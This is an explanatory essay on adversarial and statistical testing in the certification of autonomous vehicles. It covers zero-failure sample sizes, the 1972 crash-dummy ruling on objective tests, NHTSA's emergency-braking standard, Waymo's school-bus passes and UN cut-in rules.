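# Repeatable adversarial testing in the safety certification of autonomous systems

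## What an adversarial certification test has to do

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person directing each one. Examples include driverless cars, the computers that steer aircraft away from each other, and AI agents that send email or make purchases for a user. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) counts a robot that decides its own moves as at least partly autonomous, but not one that a person steers remotely. It defines certification as an independent body's finding that a system complies with the regulations, and describes this assessment as more legal than scientific.

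An adversarial test is one whose conditions a person, a script or a search algorithm has chosen to make the system fail. Engineers use such tests because a mature system fails rarely, and waiting for failures in ordinary operation would take too long. A certifying authority also needs another laboratory to be able to reach the same verdict, and the verdict has to stand if a maker challenges it in court. A skilled tester who improvises may well find more faults than a written procedure would, but other laboratories can't repeat an improvised test.

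### One manoeuvre, two kinds of test

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task within stated conditions. Those conditions, which include the roads, speeds and weather the maker designed it for, are its operational design domain (ODD). Suppose a car with an ADS is travelling at 108 km/h on a motorway when a vehicle doing 72 km/h moves into its lane a short way ahead. The ADS has to brake to avoid hitting it.

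The car is closing on the other vehicle at 10 metres per second. If the other vehicle holds its speed, the car, braking at 6 m/s², needs a gap of 10²/(2 × 6), or about 8.3 metres, to match that speed. A half-second delay before the brakes take effect adds another 5 metres. A gap of 20 metres is therefore comfortable and 14 metres is just enough, but at 4 metres no ordinary brakes will prevent the crash.

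A fixed adversarial test puts every system through the same steps, set in advance, for example with a gap of 14 metres and a closing speed of 10 metres per second on a dry road. An adaptive test chooses each step based on how the system has responded so far. The tester might start with a gap of 20 metres, shorten it each time the car passes, notice that the car hesitates in low light and run the rest of the session at dusk. Adaptive testing is better at finding the car's faults, but two cars tested this way face different tests, and a second tester might not think to test at dusk.

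A certifier wants test results to be both repeatable and reproducible. Results are repeatable if they agree when the same laboratory reruns the same test on the same system. NIST (1994), the American measurement institute, requires the repeats to use the same procedure, observer, instrument, conditions of use and location, and to be close together in time. Results are reproducible if they agree when a different laboratory runs the test, and NIST adds that a claim of reproducibility is valid only if it specifies which conditions changed. A test can be repeatable without being reproducible. For example, if the dummy vehicle at one track reflects radar poorly, the runs at that track will agree with each other but differ from runs at other tracks.

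### Who is cutting in?

The vehicle that cuts in could stand for three quite different adversaries, and a verdict means something different for each.

A hostile person tries to cause a crash, for example by cutting in and braking hard to collect insurance money, or by tampering with lane markings. Traffic law does not restrain such a person, who can also study the system and change tactics. A difficult but lawful road user only wants to reach the exit, and merges late into the smallest gap the rules allow. The automated driving system (ADS) will meet such drivers every day.

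The adversary in such a test is a search algorithm that varies the gap between the cars, their speeds and the timing, usually in simulation, to find combinations that end in a collision. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard mathematical formulation. The adversary picks a disturbance *x*, here the path of the other vehicle. A function *f* maps the disturbance to a history of what happened, and a safety property ψ describes the acceptable histories, here those in which the cars never touch. The algorithm could try disturbances at random, but it is better to guide the search toward collisions with a cost function, such as the closest distance between the two cars.

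Without limits, the program will soon generate the 4-metre gap, which causes a collision but is useless as evidence about the software. Corso and colleagues mention one remedy, a penalty on disturbances that break a set of domain rules, which keeps the simulated drivers within traffic law. Such limits let the algorithm imitate the lawful driver rather than something closer to the hostile one. A claim that a system was tested adversarially is therefore incomplete unless it states the limits.

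Their survey also separates three tasks that are easy to run together. Falsification means finding any disturbance that violates ψ. Most-likely-failure analysis looks for the violation with the highest probability *p(x)* of occurring in the real environment. Failure probability estimation asks how often violations would happen if disturbances arrived with their natural frequencies:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}\{f(x) \notin \psi\}\right]$$

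Corso and colleagues single out this last quantity as the important one for acceptance and certification. Most adversarial testing is falsification.

### What a test result does in law

The European Union's vehicle regulation (2024) defines type approval as the procedure by which an approval authority certifies that a type of vehicle, system or component satisfies the relevant requirements. No one may sell a model until the authority approves it, so if the requirements include a test, the model must pass it first. Any doubt about the result works against the maker, because the car stays off the market until the doubt is resolved.

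The United States uses self-certification for cars, meaning that the maker declares compliance and the authority may test the product afterwards. NHTSA (2020), the federal road safety agency, explains in a notice that it typically buys and tests new cars that the maker has already certified. Any finding of noncompliance is based on the results of these tests. The government therefore has to show that a car does not comply, which helps to explain why NHTSA designs its procedures to give repeatable and reproducible results, and why the statute requires standards to be stated in "objective" terms, a word the courts have given a specific legal meaning. The maker does not have to run the government's test and can rely on simulation or engineering analysis if it takes reasonable care.

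One official test of stability control uses a machine to turn the steering wheel in a precise pattern, so it cannot be performed on a car without one. In 2016 NHTSA told Google that a manufacturer could not validly certify a car if the agency had no way to verify compliance. The 2020 notice withdrew that view, so a manufacturer acting in good faith may certify a car even if nobody can perform the official test on it. This hardly counts as certification under Fisher and colleagues' definition, because no independent body has checked anything by the time the car is sold.

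A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces the practice to a series of disasters, including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. In a safety case, a test result is evidence for one claim among many, so passing a test does little by itself to show that the system is safe. A failed cut-in test does not necessarily defeat the argument either, because the maker can fix the software, or remove busy motorways from the operational design domain (ODD) and argue that the system is safe in the remaining conditions.

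Type approval can also rely on a safety case, the maker's argument that the car is safe. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reproduces the minutes of a UN vehicle forum in March 2026, where the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group described the new draft rules for driverless cars. The rules still require an authority to approve the car, but they rely more on the maker's safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria".

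To refuse or withdraw approval because of an adversarial test, the authority needs a test with a defined procedure, a defined adversary, an acceptance criterion and a result that others can reproduce. A maker facing a recall will look for whichever of these is missing. For the cut-in, the procedure fixes the speeds, the dummy vehicle, the way to measure the gap and the number of runs. The adversary might be a lawful driver who never leaves a gap of less than 14 metres. The acceptance criterion is the rule that turns results into a pass or a fail, such as no contact in 299 runs, and its author has to write it down before the first run. The result is reproducible if a second laboratory, working from the test document alone, reaches the same verdict on the same model.

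### What a run of passes proves

The figure of 299 comes from a short calculation. Suppose a system fails a certain kind of trial with probability *p*, and the trials are independent. The chance that it passes all *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When that chance is 5% or less, an unbroken run of passes would be a surprise from any system that fails at rate *p* or worse, and the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below *p*. Solving for *n* gives

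$$n \geq \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

Showing with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below 1% takes 299 independent trials with no failures. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995, and showing that it is below one in a billion takes about three billion.

The confidence level is a property of the test method. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that with 95% confidence, if the failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures in the miles driven would be at most 5%. This is different from a 95% probability that the car is safe enough. Calculating that probability requires a Bayesian method, which starts from a prior belief about the failure rate, and makers and regulators may not share a prior.

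A zero-failure rule can also fail good systems, which makes verdicts harder to reproduce. A car that fails one cut-in in 10,000, a tenth of the permitted 0.1%, has a 74% chance of completing 2,995 random trials without a failure. If two laboratories each draw their own 2,995 trials, they will reach opposite verdicts about 38% of the time, even if both test correctly. If one failure is allowed, supporting the same claim takes about 4,740 trials, and the same car passes about 92% of the time. A fixed list of cases avoids this disagreement, at least for software that responds identically to identical inputs, but the list is no longer a random sample, and a maker who knows it can tune for it.

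The formula assumes that trials are independent, but real trials are often near-copies of each other. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), which arrives at the same 2,995 trials for software that reads invoices, warns against counting invoices from one supplier's template as separate trials. Three thousand cut-ins on one track, with one dummy vehicle and the same overcast weather, are not independent either. The paper also notes that a certificate with several criteria has to divide its permitted error among them if the confidence is to hold for all of them together. With ten criteria and an overall permitted error of 5%, each criterion gets 0.5% and needs 5,296 trials instead of 2,995.

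The formula also assumes that all test cases are equally difficult. In *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024) apply it to software that estimates customers' ages at shop tills, where the dangerous error is mistaking a minor for an adult. They treat the formula as a rule of thumb because some ages are harder than others for any such program to classify, so there is no single *p*. They leave young children out of the test because the software would almost certainly classify them correctly, which would inflate the score. They also choose the age threshold after seeing the results, setting it just high enough to catch every minor in the sample, and acknowledge that this can make the software look more reliable than it is.

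The bound covers only conditions like those sampled. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes the kind of testing that supports direct reliability estimates, which uses random inputs. If an adversarial tester instead hand-picks 299 very tight cut-ins and the car passes them all, the tester can't claim a failure rate below 1%, because the cases weren't drawn from a population to which that rate could apply. Even a random sample of very tight cut-ins would yield a rate for very tight cut-ins only. If one real cut-in in a thousand is that tight, the other 999 remain untested.

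A car that can stop within 14 metres can also stop within 20, so passing the hardest braking test implies passing the easier ones. The same may not hold for perception. A camera system may handle every tight gap on the test list and still miss a pale van against a bright sky 40 metres away, because the tests varied the size of the gap but not the appearance of the sky.

Adversarial test results also do not directly give the failure rate in ordinary use. If a search produces collisions in 30 of 100 attempts, the attack success rate (the share of adversarial attempts that produce the failure sought) is 30%. That rate depends on how hard the attacker searched and does not estimate collisions per journey. Adaptive tests complicate this further because each trial depends on the one before. Testers can sometimes estimate the ordinary failure rate from deliberately difficult tests by weighting each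 result by how often its scenario occurs in real use, a technique called importance sampling, but they must know those frequencies.

An adversarial test can establish that a system fails. A single collision inside the agreed limits disproves the claim that the car never collides inside them, and no statistics are needed. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues point out that when a test uses a fixed list of cases and allows no failures, adding a case can only make the test harder, whatever system is being tested. An authority can therefore lengthen the list every year and be certain that it has not made the test easier for any system.

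### Levy and Perl's certification rule

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, want to turn statistical bounds into a rule for approving AI systems. They object that the EU AI Act and similar frameworks require evidence of safety without stating how much risk is acceptable or how to measure it. They follow the example of aviation, where the probability that a critical function such as flight control fails must not exceed 10⁻⁹ per hour.

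In Stage One of the proposal, a public authority fixes the highest acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of input variations, ε, within which the system must behave properly. The proposal compares choosing δ to setting a speed limit, which also accepts some deaths in return for mobility. In Stage Two, the developer tests the system and computes an upper bound on its failure rate. The system passes if and only if the bound is no higher than δ. Separating the stages is the most valuable part of the proposal because it stops a developer from quietly choosing a threshold that the product already meets.

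For the measurement, they use a method introduced in *RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021). It starts from one input that the network classifies correctly, such as an image of a pedestrian, and makes many copies with random disturbances within ε. For each copy, it records the score that the network gives to its highest-ranked wrong answer. It then checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and transforms them if they do not. From the fitted curve, it calculates how often the wrong answer's score would cross a set threshold, rather than counting failures. Because the curve extends beyond the recorded scores, the method can estimate the rate of failures that it has never observed. An extension called gRoMA repeats this for a random sample of images, averages the results and adds an error margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely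 to be from the true average.

Levy and Perl illustrate the rule with the camera of an automatic emergency brake. They set δ at 10⁻⁹ per hour and divide it among sun glare, scratched lenses and sensor noise, weighting each by how often a car meets it. The weighting is a sensible way to deal with unrepresentative tests if those frequencies are known. The example is a proof of concept and gives no measured failure rate for any braking system. Its numbers are also hard to reconcile, because the target is a rate per hour and the method yields a rate per image. A camera taking 30 images a second takes 108,000 in an hour, and converting between the rates requires knowing how many misread images in a row cause a crash.

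The sample size is a bigger obstacle. Levy and Perl note that a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate it in advance for δ = 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence, but they do not give the number. The standard form of the inequality requires ln(100)/(2δ²) images, or about 2.3 × 10¹⁸. At a million images a second, the test would take about 73,000 years. By comparison, 4.6 billion independent trials without a failure would support the same claim. Levy and Perl concede that Hoeffding bounds are "notoriously conservative". The method becomes workable at looser targets. For δ = 0.1% at 95% confidence, it needs about 1.5 million images.

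Levy and Perl report that the bell curve often fails to appear when the disturbances are random typing errors in text given to a language model. Their estimates were still good in that case, 94.44% against a true 94.61%, and on small aircraft collision-avoidance networks they came within 1% of exact calculation. These results are fair support for the method at everyday failure rates but very little support at 10⁻⁹, because an error of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times larger than that rate. When the curve does not fit, one of their remedies is to narrow ε until it does and declare the rest uncertified. This is honest, but it changes ε after the test, when the authority was supposed to have fixed it beforehand.

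The sample has two further gaps. The procedure draws only images that the network already classifies correctly, so the calculated rate excludes any pedestrian the network misses in perfectly clear conditions. Random sampling can also overlook a narrow region of inputs where the network fails badly, and Levy and Perl acknowledge that the procedure would then certify an unsafe system. An attacker would aim for that region, and search algorithms are designed to find it. Levy and Perl deliberately exclude malicious attacks from the certificate, following the aviation practice of treating faults as random events. Their rule supplies a procedure and an acceptance criterion, but an authority that wants to certify against an adversary would have to define that adversary and find another way to test for it.

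## The crash dummy ruling and the American demand for objective tests

American law has required car safety standards to be "stated in objective terms" since 1966, and the leading interpretation of that phrase comes from a dispute over airbags. Standard 208, as NHTSA rewrote it in 1970 and 1971, required carmakers to protect occupants in a crash even if they were not wearing seat belts, which in practice meant fitting airbags. To test a car, a laboratory would crash it into a fixed barrier at 30 mph and measure the forces on the dummies inside. Chrysler, Ford, American Motors, Jeep and an association of importers asked the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to review the rule. In *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), two of the three judges sent it back to NHTSA because the specifications for the dummy were not objective enough.

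### What was wrong with the dummy

NHTSA had specified a dummy built to J963, a recommended practice of the Society of Automotive Engineers. Two laboratories could each build a dummy that satisfied J963 and get different readings from the same crash. The neck could be stiff or floppy, which affects the forces on the head. The procedure for checking the springiness of the chest was so loose that two acceptable dummies could record very different chest decelerations. J963 set no specific construction requirements for the head, although the test result depended on an accelerometer inside it.

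The evidence against J963 came largely from the society that wrote it and from NHTSA, which had adopted it. In May 1971 the society's dummy subcommittee had noted that J963 described a research tool and could serve only as a guide. NHTSA had conceded that J963 dummies might not give "totally reproducible results" but kept them because they were the most complete set available.

NHTSA promised to issue better specifications later. The court replied that a maker can't develop an effective restraint without a reliable device to measure it. NHTSA had also promised not to hold a failed government test against a maker whose own properly run test showed a pass, so long as the difference in results came from the two dummies. The court called this promise "illusory" because NHTSA itself would decide what had caused the difference.

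Under the court's definition, an objective test has to satisfy three conditions:

1. It can produce identical results when the test conditions are exactly duplicated.
2. A rational test procedure can demonstrate the result decisively.
3. The verdict rests on readings from measuring instruments and not on people's opinions.

The court's reasoning follows from self-certification. A maker that wrongly declares compliance faces heavy penalties, so it needs some assurance that NHTSA's test will agree with its own. Getting identical results under duplicated conditions is repeatability. The court went further in its order to NHTSA and called for dummy specifications that "will assure comparable results among testing agencies", which is reproducibility. The court did not decide whether the dummy predicted human injury well, so a test can meet its standard of objectivity and still measure the wrong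 thing.

Judge William Miller dissented from the ruling on the dummy. He thought "objective" should simply mean measurable, and the rule stated its injury limits as numbers. He pointed out that the statute lists safety standards and methods of testing separately and requires only the standards to be objective. If NHTSA could order the industry to invent an airbag, he saw no reason why it couldn't order the industry to help perfect the dummy. He thought NHTSA's only duty was to supply complete specifications a reasonable time before the rule took effect.

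Miller's strongest example was a rollover test in the same standard, in which no part of the dummy may leave the car. An observer can see whether an arm has come out of a window, but no instrument measures it, so the majority's definition would seem to rule the test out. This matters for driverless cars because much of what they must do, such as waiting for a pedestrian to finish crossing, is easier to see than to measure. The majority still has the better argument about the dummy, because a carmaker cannot know how stiff a neck NHTSA will fit to it, whereas it can check by eye whether an arm has come out of a window as well as NHTSA can.

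Miller feared that the ruling would postpone airbags indefinitely, but NHTSA had a new dummy specification within a year. Although the standard had required full protection without belts by August 1975, American law did not require airbags in all new passenger cars until September 1997. Political fights over the mandate, rather than the dummy, caused most of that delay.

### A dummy built to drawings

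NHTSA had already observed that a dummy is a test instrument and not a regulated product, so the law allowed the agency to specify the dummy's design in detailed drawings. It did so in August 1973, in Part 572 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Part 572 contains drawings and parts lists and sets tests for the dummy itself.

The tests for the Hybrid III, a later dummy that became the standard for frontal crashes, cover the same three body parts that troubled the court. Technicians drop the head 376 mm onto a steel plate, and its peak acceleration must fall between 225 and 275 g. They swing the head and neck on a pendulum and stop it sharply, and the head must rotate forward by 64 to 78 degrees. They strike the chest with a 23.4 kg probe at 6.7 metres per second, and it must compress by 63.5 to 72.6 mm. A laboratory may not use a dummy that falls outside these limits. Before NHTSA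 adds a new dummy to Part 572, it also repeats such tests on one dummy, then on several dummies and in different laboratories, and divides the standard deviation of the readings by their average. It generally accepts a ratio of up to 10% in repeated tests of one dummy.

Controlling the dummy does not make the whole crash repeatable. GAO's *Highway Safety* (1995), an audit for Congress, reviewed a 1984 NHTSA experiment in which three laboratories each crashed four Chevrolet Citations, all twelve built consecutively. Standard 208 limits the head injury score, calculated from the acceleration of the dummy's head, to 1,000. The Citations scored between 495 and 954, averaging 685. NHTSA traced the variation to the test procedure, the laboratories, the instruments, the dummies and the cars, but could not determine how much each contributed.

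All twelve scores were nevertheless below the limit of 1,000, so the three laboratories would have agreed that every car passed, even though one car scored almost twice as high as another. But GAO calculated that, with this much variation, no score between 781 and 1,219 is reliably different from 1,000. When Volvo crashed seven of its own 760 GLE cars, they scored from 697 to 1,004, so at least one exceeded the limit. A manufacturer that wants to be sure of passing has to design for scores well below 1,000.

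GAO also compared NHTSA's consumer star ratings for 119 vehicle models with the results of tests that the makers had run using essentially the same procedure. The driver's rating matched in 55% of cases and the passenger's in 45%, and in 8% the two tests differed by at least two stars. The makers' tests gave the passenger a better rating than NHTSA's in 40 cases and a worse one in 26, which is only weak evidence that makers' tests favor their own vehicles. The rating tests were run at 35 mph, which involves over a third more energy than the 30 mph compliance tests. GAO had too few repeats of the compliance tests to judge their reliability, but noted that the scores were usually well below the legal limits.

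At that time makers could still influence the result by choosing the dummy, because NHTSA let them specify either the Hybrid III or the older Hybrid II. In compliance tests of cars with airbags, the average head injury score was 268 with the Hybrid III and 482 with the Hybrid II. In cars without airbags, the Hybrid III gave the higher average, 667 against 492, and makers chose it for only 18% of those tests. The cars differed too, so the dummies may not account for the whole gap. NHTSA decided to end the choice in September 1997.

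### Variation in the test track

Within a few years of the dummy ruling, truck makers raised a similar complaint about road surfaces. Standard 121 set a maximum stopping distance from 60 mph for trucks with air brakes. It specified the test surface by skid number, a measure of friction, using 75 for a dry road and 30 for a wet one. The friction of any real surface changes with time and use, so a truck might pass on the maker's track and fail on NHTSA's.

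In *Paccar, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1978), the Ninth Circuit adopted the Sixth Circuit's definition and found the test objective. A skid number of 75 is a definite quantity, even if a laboratory has difficulty maintaining it. But the statute also requires standards to be "practicable", and the court found that this test was not, because a maker would have to test on a surface substantially slicker than the law required to be confident of passing. NHTSA answered that it already allowed for this by testing on a stickier surface, with a skid number of 85. Like the Sixth Circuit, the court would not accept an informal assurance. It also wanted written rules on the time between runs, how long the wheels could lock and how much the track could curve.

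The skid number also assumed a particular tyre that was no longer in production, and its original formula contained a mathematical error. Details like the choice of tyre matter in any certification test, because the materials that define the test go out of production or change.

The Ninth Circuit also struck down the 60 mph stopping distance itself, because the equipment that makers fitted to meet it was unreliable in use. Trucks needed stronger front brakes and antilock devices, and a truck whose antilock device failed could jackknife or pull to one side. A truck could therefore pass when new and be more dangerous a few months later than the model it replaced. In one spot check, the freight company Consolidated Freightways found that 65% of the antilock devices on its new trailers were malfunctioning. The sample was small, but the court thought NHTSA should have tested more trucks in service.

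Together, the two rulings make NHTSA responsible for variation in the test, so it has to specify the dummy and the track tightly enough for a manufacturer to predict whether its product will pass. The manufacturer is mainly responsible for variation in the product, provided the standard is achievable. This distinction is fairly clear for brakes, but less clear for a camera system that controls automatic braking.

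### Emergency braking and the no-contact rule

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies a car's brakes when its sensors detect an imminent collision. It is not an automated driving system (ADS), because a person is still driving, but it must interpret sensor data and determine when to brake. NHTSA issued Standard No. 127 for AEB in 2024.

The tests are fixed adversarial tests with some freedom in the settings. In one, the car approaches a stationary target at any speed from 10 to 80 km/h while nobody touches the brake pedal. In others, the target moves slowly or brakes ahead of the car. The target is a soft replica of a car, and an international standard specifies its shape and how it reflects radar, much as Part 572 specifies a dummy. In the pedestrian tests, some of which take place in darkness, mannequins cross the road or stand or walk in the car's path, and a child mannequin runs out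 from behind parked cars. In two further tests, which check for false alarms, the car drives over a steel plate and between two parked cars and must not brake hard.

Under NHTSA's general regulations, when a standard uses the word "any" with a range of values, the car must comply throughout the range and NHTSA may test it at any value within that range. A manufacturer therefore knows that the test speed will be between 10 and 80 km/h, but not which speed NHTSA will choose. This makes the test somewhat unpredictable without making the rule vague.

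A car passes the collision tests only if it does not touch the target. This is simple to judge, but small errors can change the result. Suppose a car travelling at 80 km/h brakes at 9 m/s² and starts just in time to stop, 27.4 metres before the target. If the test driver arrives 1.6 km/h (2%) too fast and the car starts braking at the same point, it needs 28.5 metres to stop, so it hits the target at about 16 km/h and fails.

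Carmakers objected mainly to the no-contact rule. Their association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, argued that available technology could not reliably avoid contact at the higher speeds. It also warned that cars designed to do so would brake earlier than drivers expect, and that following cars might hit them from behind. It preferred a rule that would require cars to avoid collisions at lower speeds but only to slow down enough at higher ones. NHTSA kept the no-contact rule. It replied that a production car had already met the requirements for avoiding other vehicles in the agency's own tests, and it gave makers about five years to comply instead of the three it had first proposed. Allowing light contact would also make the tests harder to repeat, because a bump can damage the target or shift the car's sensors and so change the conditions of the next run.

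NHTSA answered petitions against the rule in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), correcting an error in the hidden-pedestrian scenario and refusing the larger requests. The Alliance went to court. That case has been on hold since February 2025, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins' commentary *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (2026), so no court has yet ruled on whether the test is objective or practicable.

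On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to move the automatic emergency braking deadline for large makers from September 2029 to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* reports that in preliminary tests, 2025 models had difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The proposal would also clarify the permitted errors in test speed, and asks for evidence on practicability and false braking. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which called the delay unnecessary, and especially odd because the government is speeding up the deployment of driverless cars, which depend on automatic braking.

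The test results give the makers' objection some support, though they do not show whether the cars fall far short or fail only now and then. For a certification test, the occasional failure is the harder case. Suppose a car avoids the target in 98% of runs and the runs are independent. Its chance of passing seven in a row is

$$0.98^7 \approx 0.87$$

If two laboratories each make seven runs and allow no failures, they will reach opposite verdicts on a car that passes 98% of its runs about 23% of the time. NHTSA's consumer rating programme has used a more lenient rule for its braking tests, which requires only five passes out of seven. Under that rule, the same car passes the test 99.97% of the time, so the laboratories will almost always agree. But a car that hits the target in one run out of five also passes the test 85% of the time.

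| Car avoids the target in | Chance of seven passes out of seven | Chance of at least five out of seven |
|---|---|---|
| 98% of runs | 87% | 99.97% |
| 80% of runs | 21% | 85% |

Standard 127 allows no failures instead of adopting the five-out-of-seven rule. To have a 95% chance of passing all seven runs, a car must pass 99.3% of the time. For forty runs, spread over different speeds and scenarios, it must pass 99.87% of the time.

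The 98% car can give different results under what look like identical conditions, but the reasoning in *Paccar* suggests that the test still meets the Sixth Circuit's definition. If the speed, target, surface and light are all as specified, any remaining variation comes from the car. A maker could object to the variation itself, but would do better to argue that the conditions were not really the same, because the sun had moved or the track had a dark patch of fresh tar. Neither affects a brake, but either might affect what a camera detects. The more a product depends on perception, the more conditions NHTSA has to control, or at least record, before it can attribute a failure to the product.

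### Tests for driverless cars

NHTSA now wants to write such tests for the whole driving task. It began that work on 10 March 2026, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). In the notice, NHTSA accepts that any resulting standard and its test procedures would have to be objective. The July 2026 regulatory agenda describes the plan as identifying "behavioral competencies", the things a driverless car must be able to do, and assessing them with tests that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable". The agenda scheduled a first call for public comment for October 2026.

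Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, said in an interview in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) that he wants the rules to let a manufacturer "know with certainty" whether its vehicle meets the requirements. This is essentially the Sixth Circuit's reason for demanding objective tests in 1972. Morrison hopes to finish the rulemaking before the end of President Trump's term. In *The Department of Transportation’s 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the law firm Sidley doubts that he will, since even a proposed rule is still far off.

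Sidley also reports that NHTSA has withdrawn AV STEP, a voluntary programme proposed in January 2025, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. Companies would have given NHTSA data and let independent assessors examine their safety cases and safety management. Such a review can cover situations that no track test reproduces, but it depends on expert judgement, which the Sixth Circuit's definition excludes from a compliance test. Global Technical Regulation 26, which the United States voted for in June 2026, also relies on safety cases and raises the same tension.

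NHTSA still uses judgement elsewhere. A maker whose driverless car does not comply with existing standards, perhaps because it has no steering wheel, can apply for an exemption. The statute lets NHTSA set whatever terms it considers appropriate, and in its July notice the agency describes tailoring them to each company and revising them as the software improves. NHTSA also collects crash reports, which covered 517 alleged crashes involving driverless systems between June and December 2025. By July 2026, following up with companies, including those with driver-assistance systems, had helped NHTSA open seven formal investigations and had prompted seven recalls. NHTSA can use these powers without a standard test, but it mostly uses the reports after something has gone wrong.

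### What a school-bus test would need

Cars operated by Waymo, which runs the largest paid robotaxi service in the United States, have repeatedly failed to stop for school buses. Every state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights to let children on or off. In September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta pulled out of a driveway that a stopped bus was partly blocking, crossed in front of the bus and drove off along its other side while children were getting out. Waymo said the lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's position. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted at least 19 illegal passes that autumn. Waymo updated its software in November and filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles in December, but the district reported further illegal passes after the update.

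No standard test could show whether the update had worked, so the evidence came from buses carrying children. Claims Journal reports a later recall of thousands of Waymo cars, which had driven through construction zones at speed. A construction-zone test would raise similar difficulties, and the equipment in those zones is even less uniform.

A school-bus test that another laboratory could repeat would have to specify at least the following, and a manufacturer could tune its system to each item.

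| What the test must specify | Why it matters | What a maker could tune to |
|---|---|---|
| Bus model, lamp brightness, flash rate and stop sign | A camera may recognise one bus and miss another | The appearance of the test bus |
| Approach from behind, head-on or from a side road or driveway | The Atlanta car came out of a driveway | The approaches on the list |
| Road layout and the law that applies | States differ on whether oncoming traffic must stop on a divided road | The map of the test track |
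| Speed, and distance to the bus when the red lights come on | At too short a distance, no car can stop | A braking rule that works only at the listed distances |
| Position of the sun, darkness and rain | Glare can hide the lamps | The weather on approved test days |
| Size, path and timing of the child mannequins | The car may react to the child and not to the bus | The shape and movement of the mannequin |
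| Other traffic | A car ahead may pass the bus illegally | The scripted behaviour of the other cars |
| Where the car must stop and when it may leave | A slow creep past the bus might count as a stop | The exact stopping line and waiting time |
| A parked bus with its lights off | A car could pass every other test by stopping for all buses | The lights-off bus in the script |

Testing driverless systems raises problems that did not arise under Part 572. Many of these systems need a detailed map before they can drive, so the maker may have to prepare the car for the test site and would then know the location in advance. The maker can also change the software overnight, as Waymo did, so the test document has to specify which version a pass covers and which changes require a new test.

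Four approaches, five speeds, three distances and three lighting conditions, each with and without a child, make 360 cases. A car that passes each case 98% of the time has a 0.07% chance of passing every case once. To have a 95% chance, it would have to pass each one 99.986% of the time. NHTSA would probably test only a few cases per model, and a maker who knew which ones could concentrate on those.

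The rule about the word "any" offers a partial remedy. NHTSA could publish the ranges, require compliance throughout them and choose the cases on the day of the test. A tester could choose each case in response to the last to find the car's weaknesses, because every case would lie within ranges the maker had known about for years. Neither court ruling seems to forbid such adaptive testing, so long as the tester records each case precisely enough for another laboratory to repeat it.

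If the car fails one of those cases every time, NHTSA has strong evidence. But if it fails only once in fifty runs, the maker will ask for a rerun, which the car will pass 98% of the time, and then blame the original failure on the test set-up. NHTSA would have to plan for 149 reruns of that case to have a 95% chance of seeing the car fail again.

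## Approval of driverless cars under UN Regulation 185

Countries that apply a UN vehicle regulation recognise each other's approvals under it, so approval by one authority can allow a car to be sold in many countries. WP.29, the vehicle forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe, writes these regulations. Its first regulation on automated driving, Regulation 157, uses a formula to define the cut-ins in which a car must avoid a collision. Regulation 185, the new regulation for driverless cars, relies far more on the manufacturer's argument and the assessor's judgement.

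### Which cut-ins a car must survive

Regulation 157 dates from 2021 and covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, brake and accelerate on motorways while a driver stays ready to take over. As de Gelder and Op den Camp (2024), in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, explain, such a system must avoid any collision that is reasonably preventable, and the simulated performance of a skilled and attentive human driver marks the limit of what is preventable. For cut-ins, the regulation also gives a formula. The system must avoid the collision if, when the other vehicle enters the lane,

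$$\text{TTC} > \frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2 \times 6\ \text{m/s}^2} + 0.35\ \text{s}$$

Here *v*<sub>rel</sub> is the closing speed. TTC, the time to collision, is the gap divided by the closing speed, which is the time until contact if neither vehicle changes speed. The two terms are the braking and delay distances calculated for the motorway cut-in, each divided by the closing speed, with a delay of 0.35 seconds instead of 0.5 seconds.

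At a closing speed of 30 km/h, or 8.33 metres per second, the terms are 0.69 and 0.35 seconds, so the limit is 1.04 seconds, or a gap of 8.7 metres. For the earlier motorway example, with a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the limit is 11.8 metres. The system therefore has to avoid a collision when the gap is 14 metres, but not when it is 4 metres.

The formula defines "a dangerous cut-in" precisely enough for two laboratories to stage the same one, using a closing speed, a gap and an agreed moment at which to measure both. It also tells the manufacturer in advance where its duty ends. Because the formula keeps the adversary within physical limits, a tester cannot fail a car for a crash that no braking could have prevented.

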